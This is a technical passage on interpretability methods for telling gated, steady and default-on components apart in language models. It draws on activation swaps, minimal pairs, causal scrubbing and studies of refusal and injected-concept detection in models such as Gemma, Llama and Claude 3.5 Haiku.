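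A second crossed design tested which position the model reports. The gate outputs came from an injection at one word and the router outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router's position in 38% to 40% of all runs and the gate's position in only 3% to 5%. A separate test on injected runs changed only where the router heads attended, pointing them at the token after a different word. Qwen and Llama then named the new position in 63% and 70% of runs. Gemma did so in 36% and still named the original position in 28%. In Qwen and Llama at least, the reported position seems to depend largely on where the router heads attend.

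The clean division of labour comes partly from how the researchers chose the heads. While training the mask for switching reports on, they fixed the router heads' attention on the correct position, which steered the search towards heads that affect whether the model reports and away from those that affect where. They trained a separate mask for switching reports off, and the two masks share only 16 to 18 of their 32 heads, so the upper and lower halves of the table test partly different heads. Testing the same heads in both directions would be closer to a true two-by-two design.

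The search covered only four to eight middle layers, chosen using an earlier analysis of where the two kinds of answer begin to separate. In a wider search of Gemma, at least 27 of the 32 selected heads still came from layers 21 to 27, which makes it less likely that the narrow search missed an important group in the earlier layers.

The gate heads may themselves pass on a signal that arises earlier. Zou and colleagues split the change in each head's output into two parts:

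$$\Delta o = \sum_j a_j^{\text{inj}}\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta a_j\, v_j^{\text{clean}}$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention to token $j$ and $v_j$ is what the head would write if it attended only to that token. In all three models, removing the first sum lowered accuracy more than removing the second. So the heads respond largely because the tokens they read have changed, and less because their attention has shifted. The split is somewhat biased toward this conclusion because it assigns the joint effect of both changes to the first sum. Splitting the joint effect equally, as Pagan and colleagues do for output and gain, would be fairer.

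The heads also responded more strongly to some concepts than to others. For concepts that the models located well, the change in attention score at the token after the injection was 1.8 to 5.3 times as large as for concepts they located badly. The main change in the keys was only 1.1 to 1.2 times as large, so most of the difference came from how well that change matched the heads' queries. The heads seem to be graded detectors that respond more to certain patterns, even though the final answer is all or nothing. Earlier work on the same ability used learned features and found the opposite kind of gate, which promotes a negative answer by default until other features suppress it.

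### States that never occur naturally

Two of the four combinations in the basic test pair a component's output with a run that would not have produced it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this creates unnatural states. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the state at the right edge, (1, 0), with the second coordinate of the state at the top, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. The paper also reports that three common intervention methods measurably shift the states of real language models away from their natural ones.

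Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore its direction, but it is a problem if the new state activates a pathway that natural inputs leave unused. The readout may then change as the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts by training a swap to produce states close to natural ones, and this didn't lower the swap's accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter model. They present the method as a first step, since a state can be close to natural ones and still cross a threshold.

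The risk is greater when a researcher swaps only one direction within a component's output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an illusion that can make a component look gated when nothing it sends to later layers has changed. Suppose the output has two coordinates. The first is 0 in the neutral run and 2 in the trigger run, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the readout, but it is 0 in both runs. Swapping the whole output turns (0, 0) into (2, 0) and has no effect. Now swap only along the diagonal direction,

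$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,\,1)$$

The neutral state becomes (1, 1). Its second coordinate is now 1, a value it has in neither original run, and this changes the readout. The diagonal direction seems to carry the trigger because it combines a coordinate that differs between the runs with one that affects the readout.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that most MLP layers between two communicating components are likely to contain such a direction, and that the residual stream is less prone to the problem. Other researchers dispute that the pathway in their example is dormant.

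*Whose Effect Is It?* explains more generally why a part can have a larger effect than the whole. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole output, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the readout in the opposite direction. In the example above, swapping along the other diagonal would move the second coordinate to −1, which exactly cancels the effect of the first swap.

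Methods that learn a direction by rewarding a large effect tend to find such parts. On a film-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction in the final state moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire state did. Training the direction to match the effect of changing the input, rather than to maximize the intended answer's probability, removed most of the excess. Learned directions also had effects at places in the network where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. For a component that may be gated, such a result could make T look like G, so swapping the whole output should come first and serve as the reference for any smaller part.

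## Finding the condition that switches a component on

Even if swaps show that the code head in Llama 2-7B is gated, predicting what it will do with a spreadsheet formula means replacing "code" with a condition that anyone could check on a new text. The search has six steps:

1. Collect examples from the whole range of the component's output, including weak and resting values.
2. State a condition precisely enough that someone who sees only the text can tell whether it holds.
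3. Build minimal pairs, which are texts that differ in the condition and in as little else as possible.
4. Vary the condition by degrees to see whether the response is gradual or has a threshold.
5. Search for counterexamples, where the condition holds and the component stays at rest or the component fires without the condition.
6. Measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate on text that played no part in the earlier steps.

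At each step, the thing to record is the component's own output, because the readout also depends on the gain.

### Reading the whole range

Researchers often start with the inputs that activate a component most strongly, which can make its trigger look narrower than it is. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes a learned feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations also included similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports measurements of the same effect for a feature that responds to Arabic script in a one-layer model. When the feature was strongly active, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, but when it was barely active, only 25% were.

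Weak activations matter for telling gated components from constant ones, although they matter little for many other purposes because, as Templeton and colleagues point out, strong activations have the most impact on behaviour. A component whose output stays between 1.9 and 2.1 still has top examples, and a reader will probably find some theme in them. Taking equal numbers of examples from each band of output would show that the component's output never falls close to zero.

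The choice of dataset can be just as misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to stand for one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *HeadVis*, a tool for browsing what attention heads do on general text. Earlier work had studied one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku because it selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the head's strongest examples in general text were multiple-choice questions, and it seems to attend more broadly to content relevant to what the model is about to write.

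Candidate conditions can also come from a model's weights. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) used the weights of GPT-2 Small and a single sample text to estimate how each word in a passage pushes the first-layer neurons up or down. One neuron separates British from American English. Words such as "favour", "whilst" and "BBC" push it one way, while "favor", "mom" and "Texas" push it the other. The method can find such neurons even if they were inactive on the sample text, so it can suggest conditions that a collection of examples would miss.

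### A switched head and a steady one

Induction heads have the best-known trigger condition. Suppose a story mentions "Dursley", which the model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Durs" again. At the second "urs", an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and makes "ley" more likely to come next. It finds that position because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has copied "urs" there. The induction head's proposed trigger is therefore an earlier occurrence of the current token. The previous-token head needs no trigger, since every token after the first has one before it.

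*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* uses repeated random sequences to compare where induction heads and previous-token heads attend. Random tokens have no grammar or topic, which leaves few explanations other than repetition for a change in attention. During the first copy, the induction heads kept their attention on the start marker, as they do on ordinary text. During the second, they put 84% to 93% of their attention on the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The previous-token heads put 99% of theirs on the preceding token throughout.

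A previous-token head performs the same operation at every token, but its output changes because it copies a different token each time. The head may behave less regularly in smaller models. In a two-layer model, it sometimes attended to the current token or the start marker instead.

The repeated sequence doesn't rule out some other explanations. The second copy comes later than the first, so position alone could explain the change. Replacing the second copy with a new random sequence would test this. Nearly every token in the second copy also follows the same tokens as in the first, so the heads might require a match of two or three tokens. Repeating a single token in otherwise new text would show whether one is enough.

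Not all induction heads need an exact match, either. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The head matched the "ee" sound at the end of a line, then performed ordinary induction by copying the line break to predict another one. Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". An experiment with repeated random tokens could show such a head switching on but miss most of what switches it on in real text.

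### Minimal pairs

Templeton and colleagues first saw one feature become active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in a short Python function. They then narrowed down its trigger by changing one property at a time, and each test ruled out a possible condition.

| Test | Feature active? | Condition ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Similar bugs in C and Scheme | yes | an error in Python |
| Typos in English prose | no | any typo |
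| Division by zero in code | yes | a typo in code |

They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, but not necessarily all of them.

Another of their features is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It fired on the name "bar" when the definition of "bar" added its inputs, but not when it multiplied them. The researchers then defined "bar" to call another function, and the feature fired only if that function did addition. The feature is therefore not simply responding to a plus sign in the definition of "bar".

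A template makes it easy to generate many such tests. Luger and colleagues suspected that a head in the middle layers attends to the item that doesn't belong in a group. They generated 185 sentences that listed five cities and said all five were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head with no preference would do this about 20% of the time.

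The head does this through its query and key weights. In the residual stream, a country's representation is somewhat similar to those of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turns countries into queries and cities into keys, the average is −0.47 for a country's own cities and close to zero for other cities. The head therefore suppresses attention to the country's own cities, so the foreign city gets the most attention.

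Changing a single word is a poor test if the trigger builds up over a passage. Gibson's British-English neuron adds up small contributions from many words, so replacing one "favour" with "favor" would barely change its activation. A minimal pair for this neuron would need the whole passage in both spellings.

Testing for a combined condition also takes more than one pair of passages. If the code head might respond to brackets, to indentation or only to both together, the test needs four versions of the same passage: one with neither, one with each alone and one with both. A head that needs both will respond only to the version that has both. Brackets and indentation occur together in most code, so a collection of natural examples would contain few passages with only one of them.

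### Varying the condition by degrees

A minimal pair, like a single ablation, gives only two data points. A dose-response test measures the output at several levels of the condition, which can show whether the component switches or responds gradually. The dose could be the number of matching tokens, the share of a passage in British spelling, or the distance to the previous bracket.

Suppose an induction head matches several tokens. With no match, the token it might attend to scores 5 lower than the combined score of all the others, and each matching token adds 3 to its score.

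| Matching tokens | Relative score | Attention to the matched position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 4 | 98% |

The score before softmax rises by the same amount with each matching token, so softmax alone produces the apparent threshold in attention between one and two tokens. With a true threshold, the score itself would jump, for example from −5 at one token to 4 at two. One can distinguish these cases by plotting the score, either recorded before softmax or computed from the attention $a$ as $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. For a neuron, the equivalent check is to plot the input to its nonlinear function, because a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs will have a flat response with a sudden bend even if its input rises in a straight line.

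A sweep can also reveal an unexpected limit. One early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to years. The model splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. Both the examples and an analysis of the features that the head matches suggested that it does this for all years from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cutoff, which a few minimal pairs with years like 1776 and 1850 would have missed.

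The spacing of the doses matters as much as their range. If the researchers had tried only one year per century, they would have put the limit somewhere after 1900. Some responses also rise and then fall, so the lowest and highest doses can give the same result.

### Resampling among texts that agree

Minimal pairs show that a condition changes a component's output, but the output may also carry other information that the model uses. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) tests whether the condition accounts for everything the model uses from that output. Suppose the hypothesis is that a unit checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The numbers 5 and 8 both pass, so the unit's activation on an input that starts with 8 should work just as well in a run that starts with 5. The method makes many such replacements at once, drawing each one at random from inputs that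 agree on the condition. It also replaces everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from any other input. If the model then performs worse, the hypothesis is incomplete.

The steady component T and the gated component G from the earlier examples both contribute 3 to the readout when the trigger is present. To show how to read the result, the table gives each component's average contribution in a trigger context after its output has been replaced.

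| Source of the replacement | T | G |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that contain the trigger | 3 | 3 |
| Texts that agree on a wrong condition, 80% of which contain the trigger | 3 | 2.4 |
| Any text, half of which contain the trigger | 3 | 1.5 |

G keeps its full contribution only if the stated condition matches the real one, and the shortfall of 0.6 in the second row measures the mismatch. T passes with any condition, even a nonsensical one, because its output is always the same. Passing is therefore evidence for a trigger condition only if the component fails when the replacements come from arbitrary text.

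A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applied the method to two induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. It used text that ended in tokens where induction often helps. When the two heads ran on an unrelated text, the model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. Each hypothesis's score is the share of this increase that it avoids.

The first hypothesis was the standard account, that the head compares the current token with the one the previous-token head copied, then copies the token that came next. This hypothesis recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then allowed the heads to use more information.

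| What the induction heads may use | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The current token and the copied previous token | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads on those tokens | 62% |
| The last three tokens for matching | 76% |
| Also three first-layer heads, treated as if they always attended to the current token | 86% |

The improvement from 62% to 76% is the most relevant to the trigger, because it suggests that the heads respond more strongly, or more selectively, when several tokens in a row match. If so, "the current token has occurred before" is a good but incomplete first description of when the heads switch on. The remaining improvements mostly concern how earlier heads encode the tokens.

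Restricting only the query to the textbook account gave a score of 51%, while restricting only the key gave 79% and only the value gave 90%. Most of what the textbook account missed was therefore in how the heads determine where to attend, rather than in what they copy.

Redwood Research describes several limits of causal scrubbing. It can't distinguish two conditions that always occur together in the dataset. If the indented texts are exactly the texts with brackets, resampling among one group is the same as resampling among the other. It also can't test a condition that only one text in the dataset meets, since there is no other text to swap in. It requires texts to match exactly on the condition, so it is awkward for conditions that come in degrees.

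A false hypothesis can also pass. A model may have one component that applies a rule and others that suppress its effect. If the hypothesis leaves out the suppressing components, scrubbing removes their interference on texts where the rule works, and the rule seems to explain more of the performance than it does. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later called its main contribution a set of negative results about interpretability. The group gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the method.

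### Rare conditions and false alarms

Most interesting conditions are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate matters. Suppose a condition holds for 1 token in 1,000, and a component has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The numbers for a million tokens are as follows.

| | Condition holds | Condition doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Component fires | 950 | 9,990 |

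The component fires 10,940 times, and the condition holds in only 950 of these cases, or about 8.7%. In general, for a base rate $b$, hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

$$\text{share of firings with the condition} = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

The same component looks excellent on a balanced test set, where half of the tokens meet the condition and 99% of its firings are correct. Minimal pairs are balanced by design, so they are good for showing that a condition matters but provide almost no evidence of what the component usually responds to.

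For the condition to account for half of the firings, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low takes a lot of text. If a component never fires on 1,000 random tokens where the condition is absent, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, the condition would account for only 24% of its firings.

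Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature shows that real components can do far better than the one in this example. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The feature was therefore about 3,300 times as likely to fire on a token in Arabic script as on any other token. A hit rate of 95% would imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.03%. Even among its weakest activations, 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script, nearly 200 times the base rate. The researchers chose this feature partly because the condition is easy to check from the characters, so it is unlikely to be typical.

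Some apparent false alarms come from mistakes in the labels. Bricken and colleagues also studied a feature for DNA sequences, using an automatic test for long strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The test missed sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing letters, which the feature was better at recognising. It therefore helps to read a sample of the apparent false alarms before counting them against the condition.

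A component can be gated even if only a low share of its firings are correct. It may switch cleanly on a broader trigger than the stated one, or it may have several triggers. If the wrong firings are all weak, raising the threshold and counting again may be enough.

### When the component stays silent

Text collected because a component fired on it includes no misses, so measuring the hit rate requires text that meets the condition whether or not the component fires. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to produce such text without bias for abstract features. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the hit rate without stating the condition. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated the feature and asked for 10 similar ones. The hit rate was the share of new passages on which the feature fired.

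In Gemma 2 2B, the average hit rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 for sets of about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for sets of about a million. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 had a hit rate of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The examples for each of these 82 features pointed to a clear meaning, but the feature did not activate on at least half of the new text with that meaning.

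Poor imitation explains few of the cases where a new passage failed to activate a feature. People compared 62 such passages with real examples that had activated the feature, and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the real ones. They gave the same rating to 83% of real examples.

Average hit rates for all features could well be lower, because Tian and colleagues left out features that were rare or that stopped firing when the passage was shortened. This removed 79% of the features in the largest set. They also chose most of the 15 passages from the strongest activations, so the results are less informative about weak or borderline cases.

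One known cause of misses is feature absorption. The networks that learn features are trained to keep few of them active at a time. If there is one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the algebra feature can take over the mathematics part of the representation, and the mathematics feature then stays off on algebra. Its examples would still look like mathematics in general, but if a fifth of the mathematical text is algebra, its hit rate can't be higher than 80%.

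The Arabic feature similarly failed to fire on the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. When an Arabic character spanned two tokens, the main feature usually fired only on the second, and a third feature fired on the first.

Absorption comes from the network that learns the features, not from the model under study. The model may still represent algebra as mathematics when the mathematics feature doesn't activate, so the inactive feature doesn't prove that the model's own trigger has an exception. Projecting the model's activations onto the mathematics feature's direction should show whether the signal is still present. Heads and neurons are parts of the model itself, so absorption doesn't explain why they fail to activate on inputs that seem to meet their condition.

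### Heads with several triggers

The head that responds to years has other triggers. Researchers first studied it because it helps Claude 3.5 Haiku keep track of line width by attending from one line break to an earlier one. When Luger and colleagues browsed general text, they saw that it also attends between the two parts of a year and between the pieces of a long word, such as from "ability" to "interpret". Testing the head only on text with line breaks would have given a high hit rate but missed most of these triggers.

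Years and long words could be a single trigger for the head, since in both cases it attends to an earlier piece of something the model has split. To check, the researchers took the token pairs with the largest outputs and plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along their directions of greatest variation. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers treat this as only a hint, because the clusters could lie along directions that don't affect the attention. A better test would be to split the head into three simpler heads and show that together they reproduce the original, but nobody has yet done this for this head.

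The head's outputs for the three triggers point in different directions, so later layers can use one and ignore another. Researchers then have to measure the gain separately for each trigger.

A condition can also hold in controlled tests yet explain only part of a head's behaviour. The head that picked out foreign cities in 98% of the test sentences was much harder to interpret in ordinary text. Some of its examples had nothing to do with places, and in others all the places were in the same region. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a".

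Luger and colleagues traced this odd case to an earlier head that attended from the "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and wrote information about Zambia at the position of the "a". So the trigger was partly in the model's internal state and couldn't be identified from the word alone. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected if the head suppresses items that belong together. But with the 51 other African countries, the median attention was only 0.27. A foreign country is evidently not enough to produce the full response, so something about Ivory Coast in particular must contribute.

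### Testing a written description

Models contain far too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers ask language models to write the descriptions. These descriptions are often too general. When Tian and colleagues added an automatic description to the examples in their prompt, the new passages generated from that prompt were less likely to activate the feature.

Many common scores fail to detect this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Overlap is the number of pictures where the neuron fires and the description fits, divided by the number where at least one is true.

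| Description | Share of firings it fits | Hit rate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The share of firings can't tell "pet" from "animal", and the hit rate can't tell "pet" from "dog". Only the overlap identifies the right answer. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first score "recall" and the second "precision", because they treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires.)

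Researchers tested 18 scores by damaging correct labels. One test removed half of the labels marking where the concept was present, and the other added as many false labels as there were true ones. A reliable score should fall in both tests. Only five did: overlap, a closely related score called F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures involved rare concepts. For concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, every score except the share of firings fell when false labels were added.

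Sampling can make even a good scoring method unreliable. To save money, many studies evaluate a description on a mix of the strongest activations and a few random inputs. Adding false labels lowered the correlation for 99.9% of neurons with ordinary sampling, but for only 60% with 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. If a condition holds for 1 input in 1,000, 25 random inputs will almost never include a case where it holds but the component stays inactive, and those are the cases that show a description is too general.

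Automatic descriptions can score well on the usual tests and still be too broad. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model saw the evidence for one feature and chose the right description from ten in 79.9% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. Given a description and ten texts, five of which had activated the feature, it sorted them with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the wrong descriptions and the other five texts came from other features, and the activating texts were those that had activated the feature most strongly. The description "computer code" could easily pass such a test for a feature that responds only to errors in code. It would be much harder for that description to pass if the other five texts were correct code.

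## Components that are on by default and switched off by a condition

Unlike the code head in Llama 2-7B, which becomes active when its effect appears, a default-on component is active on ordinary inputs and suppresses some behaviour. When the trigger condition is met, the component switches off and the behaviour appears. Researchers who look for whatever became active at that moment will find other components, and may wrongly credit them with the change.

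### How an off-switch passes for an on-switch

A hypothetical component D outputs 2 in the neutral context and 0 in the trigger context. Its gain is always −1.5, so it lowers the readout by 3 unless the trigger switches it off. The table compares D with the gated component G from the earlier examples.

| | D, neutral | D, trigger | G, neutral | G, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
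| Gain | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Contribution to the readout | −3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Change after swapping in the other context's output | +3 | −3 | +3 | −3 |
| Change under mean ablation, equal mix | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Change under zero ablation | +3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Activation swaps and mean ablation give the same results for D and G, because both tests depend only on the difference between the two contexts. Zero ablation does separate G from D, although it could not separate G from the steady component T. Removing D changes the readout in the neutral context, while removing G changes it in the trigger context.

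This helps only if researchers ablate in both contexts. Ablating D only on prompts that show the behaviour has no effect, because D's output is already zero there. D's strongest examples don't help either, since they come from ordinary text unrelated to the trigger. D is also missing from an attribution graph of the trigger prompt, because the graph maps only how the features active on that prompt raise or lower each other and the output.

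The distinction also requires zero to mean "off". It does for a learned feature, but the value along a direction in the residual stream can also be negative. If that value goes from +1 to −1 when the trigger appears, the values alone don't determine which state is "on".

### Declining to answer by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes replies that it doesn't know something and sometimes makes up an answer. They gave the model an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. The model apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. Features related to sports promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly.

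The "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in conversations between a user and an assistant, whatever the question. This suggests that the "can't answer" features are on by default in these conversations. Features for unfamiliar names also strengthened them. The unfamiliar-name features seemed to be on by default whenever a name appeared, since their input came from the pieces of the name and a generic feature for first names.

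When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive because features for known entities and known answers inhibited them. The researchers then changed the features directly, on these prompts and on two that asked for a paper by a named researcher.

| Question about | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | strengthen the "known" features | names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
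| Michael Jordan | weaken the "known answer" features | sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan | activate the unfamiliar-name features | not enough to cause a refusal |
| Josh Batson, less well known | strengthen the "known answer" features | makes up an answer |
| Andrej Karpathy, well known | weaken the "known" features | eventually refuses |

Without intervention, the model credited Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active on this prompt, presumably because his name was familiar. Weakening them made the "can't answer" features more active. So the condition that switches refusal off seems closer to "this name is familiar" than to "the answer is known".

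The results mostly fit a default that recognition switches off, but they come from a few prompts. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The default also holds only for some inputs. Haiku completed the plain sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" and no apology. The "can't answer" features therefore appear to be on by default in conversations, but across conversations and plain text together, they could well be gated by the type of input.

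### Default refusal or detection of the unknown?

A model could produce the same behaviour with the opposite arrangement, by answering unless it detects something unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found evidence for this in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then scored each learned feature by

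$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of those entities on which the feature was active, measured at the last token of the name. The best known-entity feature was the one with the highest score in its worst category, so it had to work for all four types. Reversing the sign gave the best unknown-entity feature.

The researchers tested both features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction to the residual stream raised the refusal rate to almost 100%. Preventing the model from writing along that direction cut refusals sharply. Adding the known-entity direction reduced them only slightly.

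Blocking the unknown-entity direction had a large effect on refusals, while adding the known-entity direction had only a weak one. This favours the view that detecting an unknown entity triggers refusal, over the view that refusal is a default that known-entity features switch off. But the weak effect of one known-entity feature may only mean that several of them normally work together. The added vectors were also about twice as long as the residual stream, so their effects may differ from those of normal activity.

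The unknown-entity feature could also be a default-on component. A feature that is active on every name until the model recognises it fires on the same names as a detector of unfamiliar ones. Ferrando and colleagues excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens, which rules out a feature that is always on but not one that is on by default only for names. Weakening the known-entity features on a familiar name can distinguish the two, because only a default-on feature should rise. In Haiku, doing this on the Karpathy prompt made the unfamiliar-name features rise, along with the "can't answer" features.

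Both mechanisms probably exist. In Haiku, being in a conversation activates a tendency to decline, and recognizing an entity weakens it. In Gemma 2, a signal for unfamiliar entities clearly contributes to refusal, whether it detects unfamiliarity or is a second component that is on by default.

That signal also affects how much the model attends to an entity's name. Some later heads retrieve facts about an entity by attending to its name, and they attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known entities, while adding the known-entity direction increased it. The signal can therefore make the model less able to recall an answer as well as more likely to decline, and the refusal rate alone doesn't distinguish these effects.

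The strength of a default varies widely between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama model refused 62.9% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects, while a Qwen model refused only 1.7%. A strong tendency to decline is very unlikely to be the default in that Qwen model, at least for questions like these.

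It is also unclear what the models detect. The same study trained a classifier on internal activity to predict whether Llama would either answer wrongly or refuse. The classifier beat predictions based on the prompt's text by 24.9 percentage points. With refusals left out, the margin was still 20.8 points, so most of the signal separated right answers from wrong ones. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents a question's answerability separately from its own tendency to abstain. A model can therefore carry information about the condition without using it to switch the component off.

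*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal states reflect patterns of knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. This is compatible with the Llama result, because models are usually right when they recall something, so a signal of recall would separate many right answers from wrong ones. The signal would fail when a familiar name leads the model to recall the wrong fact, as happened with Karpathy.

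### Gate features that say "No"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) tested a default-on mechanism on far more inputs. Macar and colleagues added a steering vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Across 500 concepts, the model reported an injected thought in 38% of runs with an injection and in none without.

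To find out what produced these reports, they first replaced the output of one MLP layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. They then split the MLP outputs into learned features and picked the 200 that pushed the answer most strongly towards "No" over "Yes". Many of these "gate features" were most active without an injection and weakened as the injection grew stronger.

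The top-ranked gate, a feature in layer 45, is most active on text just before an emphatic "no", in phrases such as "oh no" and "can't say no". A reader of these examples would see a feature for negative answers and have no reason to connect it with injected concepts, because the examples show the gate's default state but not the condition that suppresses it.

### The inverted-V curve

The main gate's activity forms an upside-down V when plotted against injection strength. It peaks at zero, and either adding or subtracting the concept's vector lowers it. A single feature of this kind can't produce this curve by itself, because its input is a weighted sum of the residual stream. If adding a vector lowers that sum, subtracting the vector should raise it.

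The curve is possible if earlier features detect the two directions separately. In a simplified version, let $\alpha$ be the injection strength, with a negative value for the opposite direction. One earlier feature has the activation $c_+ = \max(0, \alpha)$ and another has $c_- = \max(0, -\alpha)$. If both suppress a gate with resting level $b$, then

$$\text{gate} = \max\big(0,\; b - w(c_+ + c_-)\big) = \max\big(0,\; b - w|\alpha|\big)$$

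With $b = 4$ and $w = 0.5$, the gate is at 4 without an injection and at 2 with an injection of strength +4 or −4. Removing $c_+$ would return it to 4 for the positive injection but leave it at 2 for the negative one.

In Gemma, the suppression comes from a huge number of features that Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers. Each responds more strongly as the injection along its preferred directions grows. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to generic content such as interjections.

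At an injection strength of 4, removing the carriers raised the main gate's activation from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six example concepts. Removing only the top 5% of carriers had a substantial effect, while removing features weakly linked to the gate had almost none.

Normalisation could explain part of the curve. A large added vector shrinks everything else in the stream, whichever way it points, so any feature with a high resting level might fall on both sides. But normalisation can't explain the whole curve, because removing the carriers roughly doubled the gate's activity. The curve was also much weaker in the base model, before it was trained to be an assistant.

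The model's behaviour is also sensitive in both directions. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model often detected and injected the difference between their vectors, once in each direction. Both versions triggered detection in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts that the model rarely detected. If detection depended on one direction alone, at most one version could trigger it.

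### When "ablation" turns a component on

The study's main interventions set features in one kind of run to their values from the other kind. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model reported an injection.

| Features changed | Injected runs, features reset to their uninjected level | Uninjected runs, features set to their injected level |
|---|---|---|
| Gate features (up to 200) | from 39.5% to 10.1% | from 0% to at most 25.1% |
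| Evidence carriers (441,000) | from 38.6% to 13.8% | from 0% to about 10.5% |
| The 200 features that push hardest towards "Yes" | no meaningful change | close to 0% |

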